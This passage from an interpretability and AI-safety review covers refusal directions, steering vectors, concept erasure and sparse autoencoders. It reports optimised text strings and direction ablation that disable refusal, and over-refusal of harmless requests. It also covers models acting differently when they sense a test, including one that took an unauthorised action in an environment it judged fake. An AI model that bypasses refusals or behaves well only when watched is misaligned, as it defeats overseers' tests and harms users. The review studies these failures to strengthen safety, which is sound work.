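Attacks that use only text matter more than attacks that edit activations, because someone able to edit activations could probably disable the monitor too. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised strings of text to suppress one of their independent directions, and these strings got past the model's refusal 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction itself. The directions are therefore not just artefacts of editing the model. The experiment does not establish that such text would leave the reading on the better-known direction normal, but a defence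 that monitors only that direction would have no protection against text that did.

Monitoring harmfulness is more promising, because some jailbreaks leave the model's representation of it intact. Zhao and colleagues built a detector called Latent Guard, which checks whether a request's activation is closer to those of harmful or harmless requests. On Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of jailbreaks that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. But *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo* reports that different kinds of harm do not share one direction, and that a high AUROC on familiar data may reflect superficial wording.

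Developers can also try to strengthen the link between the harmfulness and refusal directions through fine-tuning. *HARC* (2026) reports that one such method improves safety without a loss of general capabilities. The stronger link may make it harder for a jailbreak to suppress refusal while leaving the harm signal in place. But the result doesn't rule out other directions that can disable refusal, so it doesn't establish full protection.

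### Why the fragility finding survives

The claim that a model's refusal is fragile requires only that ablating one direction disables refusal. That direction doesn't have to be unique, represent refusal alone, or be perpendicular to other concepts. The cones contain more directions that disable refusal when ablated. Some directions from the 11 categories work badly outside their own category, but ablating the mixed direction still removed 70% to 87% of refusals. Even if a direction turns out to combine harmfulness with refusal, ablating it has the same effect on behaviour.

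The defensive conclusions are claims about every direction and every input, so one counterexample refutes them. The corrections to the simple geometry provide several, because other directions can disable refusal and a model that complies can still encode information about the harm.

A developer releasing a model's weights should assume that users can remove refusal, and should assess what the model could do without it. The evidence doesn't prove that removal is possible for every new model, and an attack on the weights provides little evidence about what someone who can only send text could achieve. But one successful ablation is enough to show that refusal is fragile in that model, while a failed one may only mean that the researcher chose a poor direction.

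## Steering as a test or a control of behaviour

Developers steer models to control their behaviour or to test it. To control it, they add a direction for honesty or subtract one for a harmful persona, and expect the model to behave better. To test it, they suppress the direction that represents being evaluated and check whether a well-behaved model starts to misbehave. If it doesn't, they may conclude that its good behaviour did not depend on believing it was being evaluated.

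Using steering to control behaviour assumes constancy, meaning that the same push helps on every input. When steering is used as a test, by suppressing the model's awareness that it is being tested, unchanged behaviour is informative only if we can also claim an absence, namely that the model has no other way to tell.

### Average effects and individual inputs

Steering often works on average. Braun recounts the early evidence for contrastive activation addition, which steers with the difference between class means. The method shifted behaviours such as sycophancy, hallucination and survival instinct in two Llama 2 chat models, both in multiple-choice answers and in free text. Very strong steering made the text less fluent.

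Persona vectors apply the same arithmetic to character traits. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) gives the example of a small Llama model asked for career advice. The model normally suggests setting clear goals and building a network, but it recommends sabotage when an "evil" vector is added.

Steering has also appeared in plans for a commercial product. thezvi recounts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic listed steering vectors among the hidden safeguards that would make Claude Fable 5 less useful for developing frontier models. After strong objections, Anthropic dropped the plan to hide the safeguards within 48 hours.

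Averages can hide many failures. Braun tested Llama 2 7B on 36 sets of two-choice questions, each about one behaviour, using 250 pairs of examples to compute each vector and 500 other questions to test it. The measure was

m = logit(answer that shows the behaviour) − logit(the other answer),

where a logit is the score that the model converts into a probability. Steering has the intended effect on a question if it raises m. In the six most steerable sets, m rose by 2.12 to 3.15 on average, which corresponds to multiplying the odds of the intended answer by between 8 and 23. But across all the sets, about a third of the questions moved the wrong way. The share ranged from 3% to 50% between sets.

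A move in the wrong direction does not necessarily change the model's answer, and a preference for answering "A" or "Yes" may explain some of these cases. The results come from one older model answering forced-choice questions, so the one-third figure may not apply to a current model writing freely.

### Two measures that predict failure

Braun found two geometric measures that predict how well a behaviour can be steered. Each training pair gives a difference Δ between two activations, and the steering vector s is the average of these differences. The first measure, directional agreement, is the mean cosine similarity between the individual differences and s.

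For example, if two pairs give the differences (1, 2) and (1, −2), their average s is (1, 0). Each difference has a cosine of only 0.45 with s because the second components cancel out. This cancellation also makes s shorter than the differences. If all the differences have the same length, their mean cosine with s is the length of s divided by that length. Braun found that a typical difference was about twice as long as s for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable, so the mean cosines would be approximately 0.5 and below 0.25.

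The second measure is separability, the number of standard deviations between the means of the positive and negative activations along s. Both measures correlated significantly with the average steering effect and with the share of questions on which steering shifted the model's answer the wrong way.

But raising agreement doesn't necessarily improve steering. When Braun added instructions or worked examples to the training prompts, the differences agreed more closely, but the resulting vectors performed about as well as before. Vectors built from seven kinds of prompt had pairwise cosines from 0.07 to 0.86. They tended to succeed on the same behaviours, though often not on the same questions.

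The evidence that separability predicts steering success is also mixed. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which it did not do so consistently. A developer can use either measure to spot behaviours that are likely to steer badly, but neither can guarantee that a vector will work on a particular input.

### How one vector can help and harm

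The later layers decide what a push does, and they respond differently to different inputs. For a small push of strength α, the change in m is approximately

α g(x)·s,

where the gradient g(x) records how strongly m responds to each coordinate of the activation x. Suppose s = (1, 0) and α = 1. If the gradient is (1, 0.5) on one input, m rises by 1. If it is (−0.3, 1) on another, the same push lowers m by 0.3. The effect reverses whenever the gradient and the steering vector are more than 90 degrees apart.

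Braun attributes much of steering's unreliability to behaviours that no single direction approximates well. Gao and colleagues propose an explanation in which concepts are still linear but need not be orthogonal. Their cylindrical representation hypothesis starts from the difference between a model's current activation and one that would produce a fluent answer expressing the target concept. The direction of this difference is the *axis* of the cylinder. The difference is the sum of contributions from the target concept and other concepts, so the parts of those contributions at right angles to the axis must cancel out.

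Suppose the difference is (2, 0), the sum of (1, 1) from the target concept and (1, −1) from everything else. The steering vectors (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) are both 27 degrees from the axis, but the first leans towards the target's contribution and the second away from it. Under the hypothesis, the first should bring out the concept sooner. In a real model, the part of a steering vector perpendicular to the axis can point in many directions. Gao and colleagues summarise these directions in a plane perpendicular to the axis, and call the regions that help or hinder the concept *sectors*.

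The cosine with the axis therefore does not fully determine the result. Someone who sees only the total (2, 0) cannot tell which contribution came from the target, and swapping the contributions would reverse the prediction. Gao and colleagues prove that when concepts outnumber dimensions, different mixtures of concepts can produce the same difference vector. They conclude that this vector and the steering vector together do not reliably determine the favourable sector.

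Their experiments covered 100 concepts in two models, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. Shrinking the sideways part of a steering vector made the concept appear later but kept the text coherent for longer. For individual inputs, they also optimised steering vectors of 20 lengths and used the three main directions of variation among them to define a cylinder. The regions that helped or hindered the concept stayed in roughly the same place along the cylinder's axis.

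This supports a role for the sideways part, but the cylinder comes partly from the method, which finds three main directions in almost any varied set of vectors. Gao and colleagues also found almost no correlation (−0.034) between how similar two inputs' difference vectors were and how similarly the inputs responded to steering. That is consistent with unpredictable sectors, but a noisy measure of the response could also produce a correlation near zero.

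The two explanations suggest different fixes. If a behaviour's direction bends, a method that adjusts the steering for each input might work. If overlapping concepts cause the problem, the method also has to identify which concepts are present. In either case, the overall trends are reliable but the outcome for a single sample is not, as Gao (2026) writes in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*.

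### Safer on ordinary requests, weaker under attack

A steering vector that reliably changes the behaviour it targets can still make other behaviours worse. Goyal and Daumé's *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff* studied steering against over-refusal, in which a model declines harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They tested five methods on four models and designed each method to preserve refusals of harmful requests.

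The results for the difference of means were:

| Model | Change in answers to harmless requests | Change in safety on harmful requests | Change in safety with a jailbreak added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | +0.08 | −0.04 | −0.28 |
| Qwen 7B | +0.10 | −0.02 | −0.16 |
| Llama 3B | +0.32 | −0.08 | −0.15 |
| Gemma 2B | +0.18 | +0.04 | −0.16 |

(The first column is the change in the share answered. Safety is one minus a harm score from a separate classifier.)

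Across all five methods, the change in safety on plain harmful requests ranged from −0.10 to +0.05. With a jailbreak added, safety fell by 0.05 to 0.30 in every case. In Llama 8B, for example, the difference of means reduced safety from 0.55 to 0.27.

One method removed the direction for false refusals after making it perpendicular to the direction for justified refusals. Safety under jailbreaks still fell by 0.09 to 0.25. As with the refusal directions in the previous section, making the directions perpendicular did not make the two behaviours independent. A selectivity test that used only plain harmful requests would have missed most of the loss of safety.

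### What a successful vector does not identify

Suppose a vector does make a model more honest on the tested inputs. It is tempting to conclude that the vector is the model's honesty direction, but many vectors could have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, use the approximation

change in the output scores ≈ αJv,

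where v is the steering vector and the matrix J records how each output score responds to each coordinate of the activation. If J ignores some direction v₀, so that Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ produce the same outputs. If the outputs depend only on the first coordinate, for example, (1, 0) and (1, 5) steer equally well despite being 79 degrees apart.

The argument assumes that the push is small enough for the approximation to hold and that J maps at least one nonzero direction to zero. J also changes from prompt to prompt, so two vectors are fully interchangeable only if their difference has no effect on any prompt. The proof does not show that such a difference exists in a given model.

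Venkatesh and Kurapath tested steering on five traits and found that adding a random perpendicular vector of length one to the steering vector changed trait scores by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in a Llama model and 0.13 in a Qwen model. This is weak evidence, because the random vector may be too short to matter or may point in a direction that has little effect on the model. They also compared the difference of means with the direction of greatest variation in the activations. For sentiment in Llama, these two vectors were about 123 degrees apart but produced similar scores. The scores would also be similar if neither vector had much effect, so the comparison needs evidence that each one clearly outperforms no steering.

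The measured effect on behaviour is still valid despite this objection, but it does not show that the model itself uses this vector, and no other, to represent honesty.

Mishra and colleagues identify a different limit, which is that steering may put the model in a state that no prompt could produce. Prompts can be listed one by one, so they reach only a countable set of points in a continuous activation space. The proof assumes, among other things, smooth activation functions, randomly initialised weights trained for a finite number of steps, and exact arithmetic. Under these assumptions, a steered activation has probability zero of landing exactly on one of those points. Even if someone chooses a vector to force a match at one token, the activations almost surely diverge at the next.

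An exact match is a strict standard, because even adding a vector of length one billionth would produce an activation that no prompt reaches, with no visible change in behaviour. The theorem therefore doesn't show that steered states are far from ordinary ones. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work.

Their experiments on three small models are more informative. An algorithm that recovered prompts from ordinary activations failed at the first token on every steered activation. In another test, they placed examples of compliance with harmful requests before a new request. With 32 or 64 examples, a small Llama model often stopped refusing, but its activations moved further from the steered ones, so the same behaviour can come from different internal states.

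Steering shows what someone with access to a model's activations can make it do. It doesn't show whether a user could cause the same behaviour with a prompt.

*Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla) tests whether steering vectors contain the sparse features that match their concepts. The study covered 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of a small Gemma model. The matching feature appeared among a vector's top 20 features in at most 0.4% of cases, which was not significantly above chance for any combination of method and layer. The vectors with the largest effects on behaviour were nearly perpendicular to the matching features.

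This test works only if the dictionary contains a correctly labelled feature for each concept. If it doesn't, a poor result may be due to the features instead of the steering vectors. The behavioural effects are real either way, but a vector's name describes the examples used to build it and may not describe what it changes inside the model.

### Suppressing evaluation awareness

Anthropic has steered several models to make them less aware that they are being tested. *Tim Hua's Shortform* summarises the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where suppressing directions and sparse features related to evaluations made the model mention tests less often and sometimes misbehave more.

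The system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes three vectors that Anthropic's researchers built from pairs of prompts. The first contrasted agents that recognise a test with agents that don't, the second contrasted monitored with unmonitored outputs, and the third contrasted agents that behave differently when observed with agents that don't. As controls, the researchers used vectors from unrelated pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

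Anthropic subtracted each vector at every layer, at roughly the greatest strength that did not produce garbled or strange text. The model less often mentioned being tested, and its misbehaviour increased modestly. The largest increase was in cooperation with human misuse, with smaller ones in obeying harmful system prompts and deceiving users. No transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception, and steering had little effect on power-seeking or self-preservation. Even with steering, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without it. Anthropic cautions that it ran the experiment on an early version of the model, with slightly different scenarios from its main audit.

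The increase in misuse doesn't prove that the model had been behaving better because it thought it was being tested. The vectors may also have represented suspicion of the user, and a less suspicious model would help with harmful requests more often even if it had never thought about tests. The train vectors control for the disturbance that any steering causes, but not for this overlap. A vector for suspicion in situations that clearly aren't tests would be a better control.

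The small effects on self-preservation and power-seeking are reassuring only if the steering suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. The evidence that it did is that the model *mentioned* tests less often. But when Anthropic translated activations into text in a separate analysis, it found signs of awareness in 7.6% of audit turns, and in most of these the model had said nothing about a test. Steering might therefore have reduced the remarks while leaving much of the awareness in place. The steering strength was also limited to preserve the quality of the text, and full suppression might require more. Subtracting the same vector from every activation also does not reduce the difference, at that layer, between activations during a test and during real use.

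Evaluation awareness is hard to check. For example, Anthropic built a probe for it from a difference of means and found that the probe was noisy and only weakly correlated with the translated activations.

How much an auditor can conclude from unchanged behaviour depends on whether the suppression is known to have worked. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model's good conduct is a performance. If it is a performance, fully suppressing the model's awareness of being tested would reveal misbehaviour 90% of the time, while failed suppression would reveal nothing. A sincere model's behaviour would never change. If the auditor knows that the suppression worked, unchanged behaviour lowers the estimate from 20% to about 2%. If there is only a 30% chance that it worked, the estimate falls to about 15%.

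Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes cases in which translated activations suggested that the model thought it was being tested. In some it behaved well, while in others it apparently thought the environment was fake and took an unauthorised action. Suppressing the model's awareness of being tested could worsen its behaviour in the first kind of case and improve it in the second, leaving the average unchanged. These examples came mostly from transcripts already flagged as concerning, so they don't show how common either pattern is.

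An auditor can strengthen a null result by measuring unspoken evaluation awareness during steering, using a method that wasn't used to build the vector. The auditor can also run the test on a model known to behave differently when it thinks it is being evaluated. Hua describes a project that trained such models. If suppressing this awareness doesn't expose their misbehaviour, unchanged behaviour in another model offers little reassurance. If it does, the method works in at least one known case, though another model may represent tests differently.

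### Verdicts on control and testing

The claim that steering *controls* behaviour holds for averages, as in "on questions like these, at this strength, steering made honest answers more common". Evaluators should report both the average effect and the share of inputs on which steering had the opposite effect, and repeat the safety tests with jailbreaks.

Steering cannot be guaranteed to shift behaviour in the intended direction on every input. Even for Braun's most reliable behaviour, 3% of inputs shifted the wrong way. At that rate, the chance of no wrong-way shifts across 100 independent inputs is under 5%.

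The claim that steering can test behaviour holds only in a weaker form. If steering increases misbehaviour more than control vectors do, this shows that the model's behaviour depends on something the vector changed. Unchanged behaviour is weak evidence that the model is sincere unless the auditor has shown that the steering suppressed the concept, including awareness the model does not put into words.

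## Concept erasure and what it guarantees

Researchers judge concept erasure by how well a classifier can still predict the concept from the edited activations, whereas they judge steering and ablation by what the model does afterwards. A company might erase gender so that the model it uses to screen job applications cannot use it. A researcher might erase a concept to test whether a model uses it, since a change in the model's output would suggest that it does.

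A successful erasure could mean any of four things:

- No linear classifier can read the concept from this layer, on data like the data used to build the eraser.
- No classifier of any kind can read it.
- The model no longer uses the concept.
- The system is now fair, or the model has forgotten the concept.

Only the statement about linear classifiers has a general proof for real activations.

### One classifier at a time

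Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) erases a concept by repeatedly training a linear probe for it and projecting out the probe's direction. This is the same loop that separated general truth directions from specific ones. It can take dozens of rounds before new probes do no better than guessing.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, used INLP to remove information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the activations of BERT, an older language model. After twenty rounds had removed 360 of the 768 dimensions, a classifier could still predict a word's part of speech more accurately than always guessing the most common one. Their own method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), removed all the linearly readable information about parts of speech by removing 17 dimensions.

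### The equal-means theorem

LEACE uses a theorem about when linear classifiers fail. Activations have linear guardedness for a concept if no linear classifier achieves a lower average loss than the best constant guess. The loss can be any penalty that is convex (bowl-shaped) in the classifier's score, such as the logistic regression loss. Belrose and colleagues prove that activations have linear guardedness exactly when every class has the same mean activation.

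To see why equal means are enough, take a classifier with the score w·x + b. For a convex loss, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average score, which is w·μ + b, where μ is the class mean. If all classes have the same μ, they have the same average score, so a classifier that always outputs that score does at least as well as the original.

For the converse, take two classes with means μ₁ and μ₀, and let p be the share of examples in class 1. Start logistic regression from the best constant guess, with w = 0. The gradient of its loss with respect to w is

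−p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀).

If the means differ, this gradient isn't zero, so a small step along μ₁ − μ₀ gives a linear classifier with lower loss than the constant guess.

### The smallest edit

Many edits make the class means equal, including replacing every activation with zeros. LEACE is the linear edit (with an offset) that changes the activations least. For a concept with two classes, let δ be the difference of class means, μ the overall mean and Σ the covariance of all the activations. The edit is then

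r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

It reads the concept with the best linear probe, Σ⁻¹δ, and subtracts a matching amount of δ.

In the background section's example, the two clouds are centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the best probe points along (9, 1). If the classes are equally common, the formula becomes

r(x) = x − (1, 1) · (9x₁ + x₂)/10,

which moves both centres to (0, 0). The average squared change is 3.8. Ordinary ablation of the difference of means also makes the centres equal, but its average squared change is 7.0.

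LEACE makes the smallest edit that leaves every coordinate uncorrelated with the concept. For linear functions of the activation, being uncorrelated with the concept is the same as being uncorrelated with the probe's score, because the score already contains everything a linear function can predict about the concept. The closest such function to a given coordinate is the residual from regressing that coordinate on the score, which is what the formula computes. The same argument applies to any combination of coordinates, so the edit is the smallest under every inner product, and researchers don't have to settle which one is right. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that deleting a single steering direction is equivalent to LEACE when the activations have mean zero, equal variance in every direction and no correlations.

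The guarantee is exact only on the data used to fit the eraser. A linear probe trained and tested on that data has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 by construction, so He, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this test provides no evidence about new data. They estimate that, on new data, the remaining squared difference between the class means grows with d/n, the number of dimensions divided by the number of fitting examples.

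Linear guardedness still requires the concept's direction to stay the same across contexts, and more data does not help if it changes. Suppose the classes in a new context are centred at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with the same noise as before. The eraser above leaves their means 3.6 apart, and a new linear probe reaches an AUROC of 0.81.

### What stays behind when the means match

Suppose that after erasure a coordinate follows a bell curve with mean 0 in both classes, but with a standard deviation of 1 in one class and 3 in the other. If the classes are equally common, logistic regression fitted to enough data learns a constant score and gets 50% right. A classifier that uses distance from zero, with a threshold of 1.57, correctly identifies 88% of the narrow class and 60% of the wide one, or 74% overall. With ten such independent coordinates, a threshold on the distance from the origin would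 get 99% right.

Even a single threshold gets 62% right here, by assigning everything above 1.57 to the wide class. This is consistent with the theorem, which is about average loss rather than accuracy, but the statement "no linear classifier can predict the concept" is slightly stronger than what was proved.

Nonlinear classifiers recover erased concepts in practice too. He et al. applied LEACE to the activations of four image models on photographs of celebrities, using 85 pairs of attributes such as smiling and high cheekbones. They erased one attribute of each pair and then tried to recover it. On new photographs, average AUROCs were between 0.538 and 0.554 for linear classifiers and between 0.863 and 0.903 for small neural networks.

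The same problem occurs in language models. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) used INLP and several nonlinear erasers to remove gender and race, with dialect as a proxy for race, from BERT's representations of biographies and tweets. Even after the most thorough of these erasers, nonlinear classifiers predicted the erased concepts 8 to 14 percentage points more accurately than guessing the majority class would.

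Kernel methods try to solve this by computing nonlinear features of an activation and erasing the concept linearly from those features. In the example with two bell curves, an eraser that also made the average of x² equal would remove the difference in spread. But Akbari and colleagues explain that this protects only against linear classifiers on the chosen features, and a classifier that combines those features nonlinearly may still detect the concept. Belrose and colleagues also note that earlier erasers fitted with one kernel worked poorly against classifiers using another.

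According to one conjecture, nobody can feasibly prevent every nonlinear classifier from detecting a concept without destroying other information, unless they know in detail how the data was generated. Erasing a concept is probably at least as hard as finding it, and in the worst case the activations could hold it in encrypted form. The conjecture is unproven, and real models may be far from the worst case, but it is a reason to doubt any claim that an edit has made a concept undetectable to every classifier.

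### Equal overall, different within a diagnosis

Matching the overall means can also leave a concept linearly readable to anyone who knows one more fact. Suppose a hospital shares activations computed from chest X-rays so that others can detect collapsed lungs, and wants to hide which patients have a chest tube, a treatment for that condition. Of 100 patients with a tube, 80 have a collapsed lung. Of 100 without one, 20 do. After erasure, the average value of one coordinate might be:

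| | No collapsed lung | Collapsed lung | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tube | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Tube | −6 | 4 | 2 |

Patients with and without a tube have the same overall mean, but among patients with the same diagnosis, those with a tube average 6 lower. Someone who knows the diagnosis can subtract 10 from the value for every patient with a collapsed lung, then use the results to predict who has a tube.

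An eraser cannot avoid this while keeping the diagnosis linearly readable. Suppose tube and no-tube patients had the same mean within each diagnosis, 0 without a collapsed lung and 10 with one. The overall means would then be 8 for patients with a tube and 2 for the rest. The difference of 6 is the gap in collapsed-lung rates (0.8 − 0.2) times the strength of the diagnosis signal (10). To make the overall means equal, the eraser must therefore either remove that signal or separate tube from no-tube patients within at least one diagnosis. He et al. prove this for any two associated yes/no labels and call the remaining separation within a category *conditional leakage*.

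Making the edited activation statistically independent of the tube doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the diagnosis and the presence of a tube are independent coin flips, and the edited activation records only whether they match. The activation alone gives no information about the tube, but anyone who also knows the diagnosis can work out whether a tube is present.

The team tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. About 88% of images with a tube also showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. They compared LEACE with a variant that makes the means equal within each diagnosis instead of overall. The AUROCs for RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays, were:

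| What the classifier predicts | No erasure | LEACE | LEACE within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, from the activation alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

The diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.886. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the activations still distinguished those with a tube from those without. An auditor who saw only the 0.804 might wrongly conclude that the activations revealed nothing beyond the diagnosis.

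Most of this leakage is nonlinear, whereas the proof describes linear leakage. After LEACE, a logistic regression reached only 0.606 within diagnoses, so much of the 0.771 depended on the neural network. Fitting LEACE on the released data itself, to remove estimation error, gave logistic regression scores of 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis groups. The variant lowered these to 0.502 and 0.483. The linear conflict is therefore real but small here, and neither eraser stopped nonlinear classifiers.

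The variant mainly helped by preserving the linear signal for collapsed lungs. On the celebrity photographs, this benefit appeared mainly for strongly associated attributes, and the planned test over all 85 pairs was not statistically significant. These experiments all used image models. The proof also applies to language models, but the amount of leakage may differ.

### What newer erasers give up

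Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, developed a method now known as SPLINCE. It makes the class means equal, as LEACE does, but also preserves the activations' covariance with a chosen task label. They tried to remove gender stereotypes from Llama models while keeping factual gender, such as the difference between "waiter" and "waitress". For each, they estimated how much a one-unit rise in a profession's score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she":

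| Model and cue | No erasure | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, stereotype | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2 7B, factual gender | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 3 8B, stereotype | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B, factual gender | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

SPLINCE kept more of the factual effect than LEACE, but the behaviour still changed even though the covariance was preserved. The effect rose by half in one model and fell by about 30% in the other. Preserving the covariance also requires a larger edit than the minimum, and SPLINCE sometimes fails in middle layers. If someone retrains a linear classifier on the edited activations without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), its predictions are the same as after LEACE. Because SPLINCE keeps the linear task signal, it has to leave conditional leakage whenever the task and the concept are associated.

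Other methods try to make the whole distribution of activations the same in every class. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (Chowdhury, Dubey et al., 2025) derives how much information can survive this. Suppose four activations are equally common, with x₁ and x₂ from men and x₃ and x₄ from women. Sending x₁ and x₃ to one output, and x₂ and x₄ to another, hides gender completely and keeps one of the original two bits. In general, perfect erasure can keep at most the information that remains uncertain once the concept is known. The paper's method reaches this limit if the activations in each class have the same set of probabilities, possibly in a different order. Otherwise it has to randomise some outputs and loses more information.

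The theory assumes that there are finitely many possible activations with known probabilities, and that no activation occurs in more than one class. The distributions of real embeddings had to be estimated, so the results for them are empirical.

Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, trains a series of small networks that gradually reduce the statistical dependence between the activations and the concept. It brought nonlinear classifiers close to chance at predicting the concept, but it also removed information about the task, especially when it had no task labels. Newer language models lost less task information, which suggests that part of the loss depends on how a particular model mixes concepts.

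*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) uses an autoencoder to reduce this loss of other information. An encoder compresses the activation into a code that should be independent of the concept, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from the code and the concept's label. Because the decoder gets the label separately, training encourages the code to keep everything except the concept. On BERT's representations of biographies, classifiers after erasure predicted gender with about 56% accuracy, which is near chance, and profession with about 74%. At a similar level of erasure, profession accuracy was 56% for Obliviator without profession labels and 61% with them.

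Perfect reconstruction and perfect independence would provably protect against every classifier, but training on a finite sample guarantees neither. The proof assumes that everything else in a text is independent of the concept, which is false for gender if professions differ in their share of women. For one Llama model, the reported accuracy of predicting gender after erasure was still about 63%. The language model's later layers cannot use the resulting code as an activation, so this kind of erasure suits a separate classifier better than the model itself.

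*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) directly measures how much erasing one concept damages another, by comparing a probe's advantage over a constant guess before and after the erasure. If erasing gender lowers a profession probe's advantage from 0.40 to 0.30, the interference is 25%. Separating the unwanted concept from the task before erasing it raised accuracy on the worst-served group by an average of 21.89 percentage points, with comparable leakage. A developer who claims that an erasure is selective could report the interference for each concept that matters.

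### Whether the model still uses the concept

A model may still be able to use a concept after an edit that achieves linear guardedness, because guardedness only rules out linear readers and later layers are nonlinear. The outputs of two neurons that compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x) add up to the distance of x from zero, which is enough to separate the two bell curves in the earlier example. Attention can also copy information about the concept from unedited tokens.

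Belrose and colleagues address part of this with *concept scrubbing*. They fit LEACE at the first layer, pass the edited activations to the next layer, fit it again there, and repeat this through the last layer. This removes linear copies of the concept that later layers rebuild, but each layer can still compute nonlinear functions of its input.

Scrubbing can provide good evidence that a model *does* use a concept. Scrubbing parts of speech from a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. But the size of the increase depends heavily on the eraser. A cruder method that also makes the class means equal raised the loss to 3.24, which is worse than predicting each token from its frequency alone (2.90), so much of that increase must come from damage to other information. The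 choice of eraser can also change where a concept seems to matter. Removing parts of speech from single layers of BERT had its largest effect at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE.

Information about a concept that remains after erasure also doesn't reliably show that the eraser missed the model's own direction for that concept. Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, imagine a model that uses the verb "go" only in the singular and "walk" only in the plural. Deleting the direction for grammatical number leaves the direction for the verb, which still reveals the number. Removing that information too would require deleting the direction for the verb.

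Their solution is to split each activation into a concept part and a remainder, pair these parts at random so that they are no longer correlated, and measure how much information each contains about the concept. By this measure, a single direction found with LEACE contained much of the information about the grammatical number of English verbs. Changing an activation along that direction also controlled the number of the next verb in two language models. The same approach did not work for grammatical gender in French. Showing that a model uses the direction an eraser removes therefore requires intervening on each concept.

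### Fairness and forgetting

Using LEACE to erase gender from BERT's representations of biographies made a profession classifier fairer, but refitting the classifier undid most of the improvement. Belrose and colleagues measured the gap between men and women in how often the classifier correctly recognised members of a profession. Erasure reduced the average gap from 0.198 to 0.084 and lowered accuracy only from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they refitted the classifier on the erased representations, the gap rose to 0.158.

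Conditional leakage may explain this. The gap compares men and women in the *same* profession, while LEACE makes their means equal only across all professions together. A refitted classifier can use whatever differences remain within each profession. An auditor therefore has to measure fairness on the classifier after any retraining.

Claims that a model has forgotten a concept have even less support. LEACE edits activations and leaves the weights alone, so the layers before the edit still compute the concept, and anyone who controls the model can switch the edit off. Belrose and colleagues suggest applying concept scrubbing during training, so that the model must learn without linear access to the concept. They leave open whether this would lead the model to encode the concept nonlinearly.

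## Sparse features and the claim that a concept is absent

Researchers can only erase a concept they have already labelled. A developer worried about dangerous concepts that nobody thought to label needs another tool, and sparse autoencoders looked promising. These networks learn a dictionary whose entries are usually called features, and researchers then name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

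A safety argument could use such a dictionary to make three claims: that a feature labelled "deception" responds to deception, that the model is not deceiving anyone while that feature is inactive, and that searching all the features would reveal every dangerous concept. All three require monosemanticity, and the second also requires the feature to activate in every case of deception.

### What Anthropic claimed

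Much of the interest in sparse features comes from two studies at Anthropic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) studied a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers also built a dictionary of 4,096 features, which were much easier to interpret than the neurons. Separate features responded to Arabic script and to base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. The researchers argued that the typical feature was interpretable, but they found no satisfactory measure of a dictionary's quality and doubted that a "correct number of features" always exists.

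About eight months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. They found features related to lying, power-seeking and backdoors in code, but warned against inferring much from them, because representing lying is different from lying. For example, questions about Sonnet itself activated a feature that represents AI becoming self-aware and threatening humanity, but the model might use such a feature to explain that it was trained to be harmless.

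For a few features, including the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, "Scaling Monosemanticity" tested whether the concept was present when the feature was active, and whether changing the feature's activation changed the model's behaviour in line with the concept. Claude 3 Opus rated how well about 1,000 activations of each feature fitted its label. The strongest activations fitted, but some weaker activations of the bridge feature were for other bridges and monuments.

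Neither test shows that the feature is active whenever the concept is present, which a claim of absence requires. A researcher who examines only texts that activate the feature will never see those where the concept is present but the feature is inactive.

### How training produces gaps

A sparse autoencoder has two layers. The encoder computes a strength for each feature,

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ),

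and the decoder uses these strengths to rebuild the activation:

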